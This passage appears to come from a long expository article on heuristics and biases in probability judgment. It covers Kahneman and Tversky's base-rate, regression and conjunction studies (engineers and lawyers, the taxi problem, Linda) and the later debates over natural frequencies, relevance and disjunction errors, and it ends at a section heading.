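Kahneman and Tversky wrote one description to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers. It describes Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, who has high ability and motivation, is liked by his colleagues, and will probably do well in his field. The description's likelihood ratio should therefore be 1, and the probability that Dick is an engineer should equal the base rate, which was 30% for one group of participants and 70% for the other. The median answer was 50% in both groups.

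After the five descriptions, the participants judged the probability that a man picked at random from the 100, with no description given, was an engineer. The median answers were correct, at 30% and 70%. The uninformative description of Dick had thus led people to abandon a base rate that they used correctly when they had no description.

Some people may have answered 50% to mean that they had no idea. This could explain the answers about Dick, but not those about the other four descriptions, for which the two groups' medians were close to each other even when they were far from 50%.

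Kahneman and Tversky expected very high or very low base rates to have some effect even when people had clear stereotypes to go on, and they expected base rates to matter more when the outcomes did not each have a stereotype. For example, there is no obvious stereotype of a student who wins a fellowship. People are more likely to think of winning as passing a certain level of ability, and the percentage of students who win helps to determine where that level is. Later experiments, some using the same problem about engineers and lawyers and some using one about a taxi accident, found other conditions in which people give base rates more weight.

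### Why this reverses a conditional probability

Someone who ignores the base rate confuses the probability of an occupation given a description with the probability of the description given the occupation. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, this person leaves out the prior odds and treats the likelihood ratio (how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers) as the posterior odds that the man is an engineer. The two are equal only when there are as many engineers as lawyers.

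This is a milder form of the confusion that Meehl and Rosen noticed in their colleagues. A person who reversed the conditional completely would answer with P(description | engineer) itself, but the answers about engineers and lawyers do not look like this. Half of the participants judged the probability that each man was an engineer, and the other half judged the probability that he was a lawyer. For each description, the two median answers added up to about 100%, as they should. Answers that completely reversed the conditional need not do so, as in the experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel. Participants in the 1973 study seem to have compared the two occupations and divided the 100% between them.

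On the representativeness account, participants judged how much Jack resembled an engineer rather than estimating P(description | engineer). They used resemblance in place of the likelihood ratio, and the base rate did not affect their judgments because it has nothing to do with resemblance.

### Numbers and regression to the mean

When people predict numbers, such as a student's grades, they also make a mistake that is the counterpart of base-rate neglect: failing to allow for regression to the mean. When two measurements correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Very tall fathers, for example, tend to have sons who are tall but not quite as tall. A prediction from imperfect evidence should therefore be closer to the average than the evidence is.

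Kahneman and Tversky asked graduate students in psychology about a randomly chosen person who scored 140 on an IQ test. The score is the sum of the person's true IQ and a random error. The students had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true IQ.

The question did not say how reliable the test was. Suppose that the average score is 100, the standard deviation is 15, and 90% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. The best estimate of the true IQ keeps 90% of the distance from the average:

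100 + 0.9 × (140 − 100) = 136

The 95% range is then about 127 to 145, with its midpoint at 136 rather than 140.

The reason is the base rate. A score of 140 could come from someone with a true IQ of 135 who had a lucky day, or from someone with a true IQ of 145 who had an unlucky one. The two errors are equally likely, but on these assumptions about seven times as many people have a true IQ of 135 as 145, so the first explanation is about seven times as probable.

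Of the 108 students, 73 gave a range centred on 140, 24 gave a range that allowed for regression, and 11 adjusted in the wrong direction. Some of the 73 may have used a formula from a statistics course, since the usual textbook confidence interval for a true score is centred on the observed score. That interval is based on how far test scores stray from a given true IQ. Using it to say how sure one is about the true IQ of a person with a given score is another way of reversing a conditional probability.

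Other studies compared predictions with evaluations of the evidence. Participants read what a counsellor had supposedly written about several college freshmen. One freshman was described as intelligent, self-confident, well-read, hard-working and inquisitive. An evaluation group estimated what percentage of the class had descriptions that indicated higher ability. A prediction group estimated each student's grades at the end of the year and position in the class.

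The predictions were about as spread out as the evaluations. They should have been much closer to the middle, because a counsellor's first impression is a poor guide to a year's grades. When each description was a list of five adjectives, the average standard deviation was 25.7 percentile points for evaluations and 24.0 for predictions. When each was a paragraph, the figures were 22.2 and 21.4. Neither difference was significant. In a master's thesis that Kahneman and Tversky summarise, R. Beyth found the same result with descriptions of a single practice lesson by a student teacher. People who predicted how good the teacher would be five years later gave much the same ratings as people who judged the lesson.

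People do allow for regression when the evidence seems to measure something different from the outcome. In another experiment, three groups predicted the grade point averages of ten students from the same ten percentile scores. The first group read that the scores showed the students' position in their class by grades, so it only had to convert one scale into another. The second read that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's results could vary considerably with sleep and mood. The third read that they came from a test of sense of humour, which could not predict grades accurately.

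| What the scores measured | Standard deviation of predicted grades |
|---|---|
| Position in class by grades | 0.91 |
| Mental concentration | 0.87 |
| Sense of humour | 0.69 |

There was no significant difference between the first two groups, although the concentration test was plainly unreliable. The predictions from sense of humour were less extreme, but they would have been appropriate only if humour and grades had a correlation of about 0.70, which is strong for a test that supposedly could not predict grades accurately. These results suggest that people respond to whether evidence seems relevant but pay little attention to whether it is reliable.

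Experience did not prevent the mistake. Officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates at officer training school. They knew from research that their predictions correlated with the results at only 0.2 to 0.4. With a correlation of 0.3, a candidate the board rates two standard deviations above average should have a predicted grade only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Yet the officers' predictions were as spread out as the actual grades, except that they predicted fewer failures. They may have been trying to produce a realistic set of grades rather than the best guess for each candidate, but their individual predictions would still be too extreme.

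When people notice regression, they often invent a cause for it. Instructors at a flight school had followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-executed manoeuvre. They found that pilots usually did worse on the next attempt after high praise for a difficult manoeuvre, and concluded that praise was harmful. But an exceptionally good manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next one will probably be worse whatever the instructor says. Kahneman and Tversky asked the graduate students how a psychologist should reply to the instructors, and not one mentioned regression. Some suggested that praise makes pilots overconfident, and others doubted that the instructors' observation was correct. People usually praise good performances and punish bad ones, so regression alone will make punishment seem to work and praise seem to fail.

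### Confidence in the wrong predictions

If people judge by fit, they should be most confident when all the evidence fits together. Kahneman and Tversky found that this can make them more confident in worse predictions. Participants predicted college grades from two pairs of aptitude tests, and read that all four tests predicted grades equally well. The tests in one pair were highly correlated, and those in the other were uncorrelated. People were more confident when they used the correlated tests, whose scores usually agreed, although the uncorrelated tests allowed better predictions.

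The uncorrelated tests predict grades better, because the second test adds information that the first does not contain. If each test alone has a correlation of 0.5 with grades, two uncorrelated tests together have a correlation of 0.71 with grades, but two tests that have a correlation of 0.8 with each other reach only 0.53, because the second mostly repeats the first.

People were also more confident when they predicted very high or very low grades than when they predicted average ones. Those extreme predictions are the most likely to be far off, because they allow too little for regression. Kahneman and Tversky called this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity, and noted that it often persists even in people who know about it. An interviewer may know that interviews are unreliable and still feel sure about a candidate.

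### Repeating the 1973 studies

In *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, Chan and Feldman (2024) plan to repeat all seven studies in the 1973 paper online with American participants. They intend to follow the original procedure closely in five, including the study of engineers and lawyers. For the Tom W. study and the study of stated accuracy, they plan conceptual replications, which test the same ideas but change the procedure more.

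The plan gives no real effect sizes and no evidence about which of the original results replicate. Its results section uses randomly generated data to show reviewers what the finished paper will look like, and its abstract has blanks for the effects that succeed and fail.

About 800 participants will each take part in all seven studies, which could make them more alert to base rates as they go along. In *Reply to 2nd RNR decision letter reviews #609*, the researchers say they will check for this by comparing people who saw a particular study first with people who saw it later. They have also set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 because they are testing many effects at once.

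A significance test will not be very informative for the engineers and lawyers problem, because the original experiment already found a significant effect of the base rate. A precise estimate of the effect's size would be more useful, since it would show how far people's answers fall short of the factor of 5.44 that Bayes' rule requires.

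## When people do use base rates

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people in their 1973 studies neglected base rates because they judged probability by resemblance. But people also neglect base rates in problems that contain no stereotype, so resemblance cannot be the only cause. In some other problems, people use base rates quite well alongside other evidence.

### The taxi problem

One night a taxi hits someone and drives away. In that city, 85% of the taxis belong to the Green company and 15% to the Blue company. A witness says the taxi was Blue. The court tests the witness in similar conditions, and the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the taxi was Blue?

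Kahneman and Tversky introduced this problem in 1972 and worked out the answer in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). The probability that the taxi was Blue and the witness got it right is 0.15 × 0.80, or 0.12. The probability that it was Green and the witness got it wrong is 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.17. The witness therefore says "Blue" with a probability of 0.29, and the probability that the taxi was Blue, given that answer, is 0.12/0.29, about 41%. This assumes that Green and Blue taxis are equally likely to have accidents, and that the witness was as accurate on the night as in the test.

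The median and most common answer is usually 80%. People do understand the base rate, since almost everyone answers 15% when the problem leaves out the witness.

In this city, a witness who says "Green" is right 96% of the time, but one who says "Blue" is right only 41% of the time, because so many of the taxis that look Blue to the witness are Green. The witness's overall accuracy of 80% is an average over both colours. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, describes the tempting but mistaken argument that because the witness is right 80% of the time, there is an 80% chance that the witness is right this time.

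Tversky and Kahneman agreed that representativeness does not readily explain such answers, and wrote that base-rate neglect is "far more general". They cited a question that Casscells and colleagues put to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, and the question asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. If the test detects every case, about 50 healthy people in 1,000 will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, while almost half said 95%.

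### Causal base rates

Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version of the taxi problem in which the two companies are about the same size, but Green taxis have 85% of the accidents and Blue taxis have 15%. The correct answer is still 41%. This time the median answer was 60%, though individual answers varied widely. Using the adjustable weight introduced earlier for the engineers and lawyers, an answer of 80% corresponds to a base-rate weight of 0, and 60% to a weight of about 0.57.

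Tversky and Kahneman called the second base rate causal, because it suggests that Green drivers are careless, which would make any Green taxi more likely to have an accident. They called the first one incidental, because the number of Green taxis in a city is no reason to expect a particular Green taxi to hit someone. *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs* quotes a later passage in which Kahneman wrote that people who read the original version "do not know how to use the base rate and often ignore it".

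Icek Ajzen had found a similar difference in 1977. Participants read a short account of a student's academic ability and judged the probability that the student had passed an exam. In the causal version, either 75% of the class had passed or 75% had failed, which implied that the exam was easy or hard. In the incidental version, the same percentages described a sample that a researcher had deliberately selected to contain mostly students who had passed or mostly students who had failed. These percentages affect the chance that a student from the sample passed, but they don't indicate how hard the exam was.

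The causal base rate changed the average answer by 34 percentage points and the incidental one by 12. The change should have been 50 points if the description of the student revealed nothing about the student's chances, and smaller if it revealed something. The people who read the causal version may therefore have been close to the right answer. In a second experiment, participants predicted whether students would choose history or economics. The popularity of the courses changed the answers by 29 points, but the proportions in a sample chosen by a professor changed them by only 2.5, which was not statistically significant.

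A base rate can also have little effect if people attribute it to the wrong cause. Nisbett and Borgida told participants that few people in an earlier experiment had helped a stranger in distress. This barely changed participants' predictions about one of those people, whom they had seen in a short filmed interview. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that participants thought the group was unusually callous, when they should have concluded that the situation discouraged people from helping. In several later studies, base rates affected predictions once the researchers stressed that the group was typical.

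### Perceived relevance

Bar-Hillel proposed a broader explanation in 1980. People rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem to the case. They use the piece that seems most relevant and ignore the others, combining pieces only if they seem equally relevant. Information seems more relevant if it is about the particular case or suggests a cause.

This would explain why people neglect base rates whether or not a stereotype is involved. The description is about Jack and the witness's statement is about the taxi in the accident, while the base rates are about engineers or taxis in general. Representativeness may still explain how people get from Jack's description to a judgement about his job but, as Bar-Hillel points out, not why they fail to combine that judgement with the base rate.

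One of Bar-Hillel's problems gave only statistics about a population, with no witness or description of an individual. In the problem, 80% of people aged 25 to 35 are married and 20% are single, and the percentage who die by suicide is three times as high among single people as among married people. Of 100 people in this age group who died by suicide, how many were single? The correct answer is 43, because the ratio of single to married people among these deaths is 20 × 3 to 80 × 1, or 60 to 80, and 60 is about 43% of 140. The median answer was 75, which would be right only if half the age group were single. Of the two statistics, only the difference in suicide rates suggests a cause.

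Bar-Hillel then tried to make the two kinds of information equally relevant, while keeping the numbers from the taxi problem. One problem made the base rate more relevant. A pumping station had two motors, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%, and a device that was right four times out of five pointed to the more reliable motor as the cause of a new breakdown. Another problem made the evidence less specific. The injured pedestrian remembered hearing an intercom, rather than identifying the taxi's colour, and 80% of the smaller company's taxis had intercoms, compared with 20% of the larger company's. The correct answer to each problem in the table is 41%.

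| Problem | Base rate | Evidence | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original taxi problem | 15% of taxis | Witness | 80% |
| Taxi problem with accident rates | 15% of accidents | Witness | 60% |
| Motors | 15% of breakdowns | Testing device | 40% |
| Intercom | 15% of taxis | Intercom | 48% |

The medians for the motor and intercom problems are close to 41%, but this does not mean most people reasoned correctly. In Bar-Hillel's seven problems of these two types, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, and the most common answer overall was still 80%.

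People can combine two uncertain facts, though not always correctly. When a witness who was 80% accurate said the taxi belonged to the smaller company and another who was 70% accurate said it belonged to the larger one, most participants gave an answer close to halfway between the two. But when both witnesses named the smaller company, 24 of 29 participants answered 75%, again halfway between. Even someone who ignored the base rate should have answered 90%, because two independent witnesses who agree are better evidence than either alone.

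Bar-Hillel did not ask participants to rate relevance or measure it separately in any other way, which weakens this account. The paper also offers no theory of what makes information seem relevant beyond the two suggestions about specific cases and causes. Lyon and Slovic came closer to a direct test by showing people arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, and that both did. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, even though they had also been shown the correct one, so they had not simply overlooked the base rate.

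### Seeing the random draw

A base rate of 30% engineers is a good starting point for judging Jack only if his description was picked at random from the 100. Participants in the 1973 study read that it had been, but Kahneman and Tversky had made the descriptions up. Anyone who suspected this had a reason to ignore the base rate.

In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) repeated the experiment with 97 students at the University of Constance. About half read that the descriptions were a random selection, as in the original. The rest saw ten sheets of paper, three or seven marked E for engineer and the others marked L for lawyer. The experimenter folded the sheets and put them in an empty urn, and the student drew one and read the description on it. Each student did this for six descriptions.

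| | Average difference between the groups with 30% and 70% engineers | Difference that Bayes' rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read about the random selection | 9.8 points | About 28 points |
| Students who drew the descriptions | 17.3 points | About 27 points |

The effect was largest for Dick, whose description was useless for telling engineers from lawyers. The difference between the groups should have been 40 points, but it was 1.2 for students who read about the selection and 17.8 for students who drew the sheets.

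The draw only appeared to select a description. The experimenters had put the same description on every sheet in an urn so that every student would judge all six. The students could not tell, so the experiment does show that a convincing random draw makes people rely more on the base rate. But the students also watched the experimenter mix the E's and L's six times, which would have drawn their attention to the base rate even if they had never doubted the written assurance.

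Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that the representativeness heuristic was an inadequate explanation, but the students' own accounts give it more support. Of those who read about the selection, 26% said that they had relied only on how well the description fitted their idea of an engineer or a lawyer, compared with 14% of those who drew the sheets. In both groups, about another 41% said that they had considered the fit first and used the base rate only if the fit did not settle the matter, so most students in each group started with resemblance.

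In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues used a problem familiar to football fans. They asked people to estimate the probability that a team in the German league won a randomly chosen game, given its record for the season and the half-time score. In one version, the team won 10 of its 34 games that season and was one goal ahead at half-time. Other versions varied the number of wins and the half-time score. The median answers were close to what Bayes' rule would give if a one-goal lead had a likelihood ratio of 2. For the team with 10 wins, the prior odds are 10/24, so the posterior odds with a one-goal lead are 20/24, or a probability of 45%. None of the 48 people who judged teams with different records ignored the base rate. Another 144 people, who each judged a team with only one record, also used it.

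The researchers chose the likelihood ratio of 2 to fit the answers, so the result shows that people combined the two facts correctly, but not that their estimates were accurate. In the 1985/86 season the actual ratio was about 3, which would give this team a 56% chance. People gave the half-time score too little weight, as Edwards's participants did with poker chips.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the good performance to people's experience of revising their expectations during a match. But a team's record is also a causal base rate, because it shows how good the team is. Tversky and Kahneman's account would therefore predict the same result.

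### How common is base-rate neglect?

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that researchers had "oversold" the fallacy. According to Koehler, the literature, including the work on engineers and lawyers, shows that people almost always use base rates to some extent. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual.

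Koehler also doubted that Bayes' rule was a suitable standard for many of the tasks. Real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date, and a person may have aims other than accuracy. Koehler wanted researchers to study realistic decisions and to check people's assumptions and goals before counting their answers as errors.

Some published replies accepted much of this but argued that it went too far. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. *Nuancing should not imply neglecting* (1996) welcomed a more careful interpretation but warned against treating the effects as explained away.

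In *First things first*, McCauley (1996) questioned the distinction between base rates and individuating information. Under Bayes' rule, they differ only in which comes first. In the taxi problem, someone could start from the witness's statement, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that the taxi was Blue, then multiply by 15/85 after learning how many taxis each company has, and get the same answer. If people give the two facts different weights, the reason must be psychological, such as how relevant each one seems.

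Koehler claims that people almost always use base rates, but they could still give them too little weight, as they did in the 1973 study of engineers and lawyers. Koehler's evidence counts against the stronger claim that people routinely ignore base rates.

### Natural frequencies

Gigerenzer thought that many of the difficulties came from presenting the information as percentages. Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, a reply to Koehler, gives an example from an application for an American green card, which required an HIV test. On the way to the test, Gigerenzer wondered how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the virus. In percentages, the information was:

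- About 0.02% of German men have the virus.
- If a man has the virus, there is a 99% chance that he tests positive.
- If a man does not have the virus, there is a 0.5% chance that he tests positive.

Bayes' rule gives:

(0.0002 × 0.99) / (0.0002 × 0.99 + 0.9998 × 0.005) = about 4%

This is hard to work out while driving, so Gigerenzer turned the percentages into numbers of people:

- Of 10,000 men, 2 have the virus, and both will probably test positive.
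- Of the 9,998 who do not have the virus, about 50 will test positive.

So 52 men test positive, and 2 of them have the virus, which is again about 4%. The calculation is now a/(a + b), where a is the number of men who test positive and have the virus, and b is the number who test positive but do not have it.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. A person would get them by examining 10,000 men and tallying the results. The two counts already include the base rate, since 2 is small and 50 is large mainly because so few men have the virus. A person can therefore reach the right answer without thinking about the base rate. Not all frequencies include it. Someone who knew only that 99 of every 100 infected men and 5 of every 1,000 uninfected men test positive would still need to find out how many men are infected.

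People answer such problems better with natural frequencies, which shows that they can reason correctly about them, but not that they give base rates the right weight when combining them with other evidence. Gigerenzer compares the mind to a pocket calculator designed for decimal numbers. If someone enters binary numbers and gets nonsense, it does not follow that the calculator cannot multiply.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) compared the two formats in a large study. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that 48% of answers were correct with frequencies and 22% with probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite lower figures from a larger body of evidence, a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs. It found that 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and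 4% with probabilities, a large improvement that still left three-quarters of people with the wrong answer.

Later results vary around this figure. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody correctly interpreted test results given as percentages, while almost 30% did with natural frequencies. In three online studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, only 14% to 17% of people were correct even with natural frequencies.

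Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who went wrong had turned the counts back into percentages and then struggled with the more complicated formula. The researchers suggest that this is a habit from school, where German students mostly learn to solve such problems with probabilities.

The benefit of natural frequencies has two main explanations. Gigerenzer argues that people learned about risks by counting cases long before anyone invented percentages, so the mind may have evolved to work with counts. Barbey and Sloman (2007) attribute the benefit to nested sets. With natural frequencies, people can easily see that the 2 infected men are among the 52 who test positive, and can then use their general ability to reason about parts and wholes. On this view, anything else that makes the subsets clear, such as a good diagram, should help too.

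Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, tested the two explanations by looking at differences between people. If the mind handles natural frequencies automatically, a person's ability or willingness to think carefully should make little difference. But differences in how people think predicted who got the right answer, which fits the nested-sets explanation better. The low success rates also suggest that natural frequencies make the problem easier, but that solving it still takes some thought.

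### Can a judgement about one event be wrong?

Gigerenzer (1991) also made the more basic objection that, on the frequentist view of statistics, a single event has no probability. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of similar cases, whereas a single event either happens or does not. If that view is right, people who say there is an 80% chance that this particular taxi was Blue cannot be mistaken about its probability. Gigerenzer used the same argument about the conjunction fallacy, which is also less common when the question asks for frequencies.

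Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that most people do not share this view of probability. They argued that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, even if nobody can put an exact number on that person's chance of survival. They added that most people consider this statement true, not meaningless, and would call its denial a mistake.

This answer works well when the error is putting two probabilities in the wrong order, because no exact number is needed. It gives weaker support to the claim that 41% is the only correct answer to the taxi problem. However, a frequentist can restate that problem as a question about many similar accidents. If the witness said "Blue" after 100 of them, the taxi would be Blue in about 41. Even Gigerenzer's calculation about the HIV test began with a question about one person's result.

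The wording of the question does not explain base-rate neglect by itself either. The most common answer to Bar-Hillel's suicide problem was 75, both when it asked for a number out of 100 and when it asked for the chances that one individual was single. The problem gave the suicide rates as a ratio rather than as natural frequencies, so people still had to bring in the base rate themselves. This suggests that asking for a frequency helps much less if the information is not also in a form that includes the base rate.

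### Noticing the conflict

People whose answers ignore the base rate may still have noticed that it conflicts with the description. To find out, researchers compare conflict problems, in which the base rate and the description disagree, with no-conflict problems, in which they agree. Suppose that a group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and that the description of one member sounds like an engineer. This is a conflict problem, but it would be a no-conflict problem if the group contained 995 engineers and 5 lawyers. Someone who paid no attention to the base rate should respond to both in the same way.

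In the 2025 study *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, participants had to answer quickly, sometimes according to their beliefs about the person and sometimes according to the statistics. In the first experiment, they took longer on conflict problems than on no-conflict problems and were less confident in their answers (an average rating of 5.27, compared with 5.54). They also gave lower probabilities on conflict problems under both instructions, so the base rate affected their answers even when they were trying to go by the description.

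This is evidence against the idea that people notice base rates only if they stop and think. *Metareasoning*, a 2025 overview, describes a theory that people have fast "logical intuitions" as well as intuitions from heuristics such as representativeness. In the engineers and lawyers problem, a person would quickly sense both that the base rate matters and that the man sounds like an engineer. The second intuition is often stronger, so it decides the answer.

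In other experiments, when the base rate and the description disagreed, estimates tended to fall into two groups, one close to the base rate and the other far from it. This suggests that people resolve the conflict in different ways, and an average that shows partial neglect of the base rate may hide such a split. The strategies that students reported to Gigerenzer and colleagues varied similarly.

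Slower and less confident answers do not prove that people have an intuitive grasp of probability. The 2025 experiment used extreme base rates, and a number such as 995 out of 1,000 may catch people's attention and make them hesitate even if they have no idea how to combine it with a description. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, a study in which people judged whether conclusions followed from premises, gives some reason for caution. People were more confident when logic and belief agreed if the argument was valid, as the theory predicts, but more confident when the two disagreed if it was invalid. An intuition about logic should have had the same effect in both cases, so people were probably responding to some simpler feature of the arguments.

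## The conjunction fallacy and the wording of the question

Many disputes about base rates concern numbers that a problem leaves out or that people may reasonably doubt. The conjunction rule avoids this difficulty because it only determines which of two probabilities is larger, and the answer is the same whatever the numbers are.

### The conjunction rule

The rule is that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. Counting shows why. Suppose that 100 women fit a certain description and 5 of them are bank tellers. Every feminist bank teller among the 100 is one of those 5, so there are at most 5 feminist bank tellers, and fewer if any of the 5 is not a feminist. In general:

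P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) is at least as large as P(A and B).

The rule holds whether or not the two events are independent. It also holds in several rival theories of probability, including one by L. J. Cohen, the philosopher who denied that experiments could show intuition to be irrational. Most of the argument has therefore been about whether people who seem to break the rule understood the question as the experimenters intended.

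### Linda and Bill

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested the conjunction rule on more than 3,000 people. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Eight statements about her follow, including that she is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is both. The other five are fillers, such as that she teaches in an elementary school. A second problem describes Bill, a dull and unimaginative man who was good at mathematics. The statements about him include that he is an accountant, that he plays jazz for a hobby, and that he is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby.

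Eighty-eight students ranked the statements by how much Linda or Bill resembled the typical member of each class. For Linda, 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". For Bill, 87% gave the corresponding order. These are valid judgments of resemblance, because adding "feminist" to "bank teller" gives the category another feature in common with Linda, just as adding eyebrows to a drawing of a face makes it more like another face with eyebrows.

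The mistake is to rank the statements by probability in the same order as by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman looked for it with three kinds of test. In an indirect test, one group judges the conjunction and another group judges its parts, so no participant can compare them. In a direct-subtle test, the same person ranks the conjunction and its parts in a longer list. A direct-transparent test makes it obvious that one statement includes the other.

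The table gives the share of people in the direct-subtle test who ranked the conjunction above its less likely part.

| Participants | Bill | Linda |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no training in statistics | 92% | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course | 86% | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses | 83% | 85% |

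The researchers had expected errors in the indirect test but thought that people who saw both statements would notice the problem. Seeing both made almost no difference. In both kinds of test, the untrained students gave "feminist bank teller" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable.

The average rankings by probability closely matched the average rankings by resemblance, with correlations of 0.98 for Linda and 0.96 for Bill. The match suggests that people judged probability by resemblance, since they do not always judge resemblance by how common something is. In one group, 65% said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced more than four times.

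### Making the comparison obvious

Tversky and Kahneman described their transparent tests as "increasingly desperate" attempts to get people to follow the conjunction rule. All the participants in the table were undergraduates without statistical training, except those in the last row.

| Task | Participants | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of "bank teller" and "bank teller and active feminist" | 142 | 85% |
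| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller" changed to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose one of the two to bet on, for a possible $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

Another 58 undergraduates read two arguments. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The second was that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of them.

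Training in statistics made little difference when people rated the two statements as part of a list of eight, but a large difference when they rated them side by side. The trained students apparently had the same impression of Linda as everyone else, but were better at recognising that the rule should override it. In interviews, people without training usually said they had noticed that one statement included the other, but had not seen why this mattered. One accepted the rule and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

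Expert knowledge did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories, including one of a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is a typical symptom of this condition, and partial paralysis is very untypical. Over five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. When a separate group of 24 physicians later discussed their errors, they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

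### Errors without a description

When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch of Linda and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", the error almost disappeared, and nearly everyone ranked the conjunction as less probable than either of its parts. But people also make conjunction errors in problems that don't describe a person.

In one problem, Mr. F. is picked at random from a health survey of men of all ages in British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Nothing in the problem makes Mr. F. seem older, but age is connected with heart attacks. When the researchers broke this connection by asking whether Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, only 29% made the error.

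In the Linda problem, the added detail fits the description, whereas in the Mr. F. problem it helps to explain the other event. Forecasts can go wrong for the same reason. In 1982, professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and their mean was 0.47%. The invasion gave the second group a reason to expect the suspension, although relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

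A causal connection can make a conjunction seem more probable than both its parts. One problem described a student runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Of 96 students, 48% thought he was more likely to run the second half in under 1:55 and finish in under 4 minutes than to do either one. If they had averaged the probabilities of the two parts, they would have ranked the conjunction between them.

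These results complicate the explanation by representativeness. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 definition allowed an effect to represent its cause, so the word could apply to all these errors. But for the Mr. F. problem they gave a more specific explanation, that people's judgement of the conjunction is biased by how strongly they connect age with heart attacks. In a third kind of conjunction error, people expected a few pages of a novel to contain more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, though all seven-letter words ending in "-ing" have "n" in the sixth place. Tversky and Kahneman explained this error by availability, since words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of.

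A conjunction error therefore shows that someone has not applied the conjunction rule, but not how they reached their answer instead. The case for representativeness is stronger in the Linda problem, because separate rankings of resemblance predict the error and removing Linda's description almost eliminates it. Later theories attribute conjunction errors to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail, or to random noise in people's estimates.

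### Disjunction errors

A disjunction is an "or" statement, and it cannot be less probable than any of its parts. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, tested whether people follow this rule. Participants read a short description and ranked seven categories, which included places and some categories that contained others, such as South America and Brazil. South America is Brazil or Argentina or one of several other countries, so it cannot be less probable than Brazil.

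*How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (1992), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the same mistake can be described either way, since being in Brazil is the same as being in South America and in Brazil. Using place names avoids the word "and", which people might misunderstand.

In one description, Dorit writes home from an English-speaking country with modern technology, unspoilt landscapes and wild animals. The options included South Africa, Africa, Holland and Europe. In problems like this, most people ranked the narrower category that fitted the description above the broader one, both when they judged probability and when they chose what to bet on.

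Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, object that the description requires a country as the answer, so "Africa" is unsuitable. They point out that 43% of participants also ranked Holland as more probable than Europe, although neither fits the description. Bar-Hillel and Neter's representativeness account predicts that people will prefer the broader category in such cases. The result therefore suggests that wanting to name a country explains some of the errors. This explanation is less convincing for the bets, because someone who bets on Africa also wins if Dorit is in South Africa.

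People make similar errors when the question does use "or". In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found that people often judged "A or B" less likely than one of its parts. They also found that this was not because people took the phrase to mean "A or B, but not both". The errors looked more as if people had averaged the two likelihoods.

### "Bank teller" without feminism

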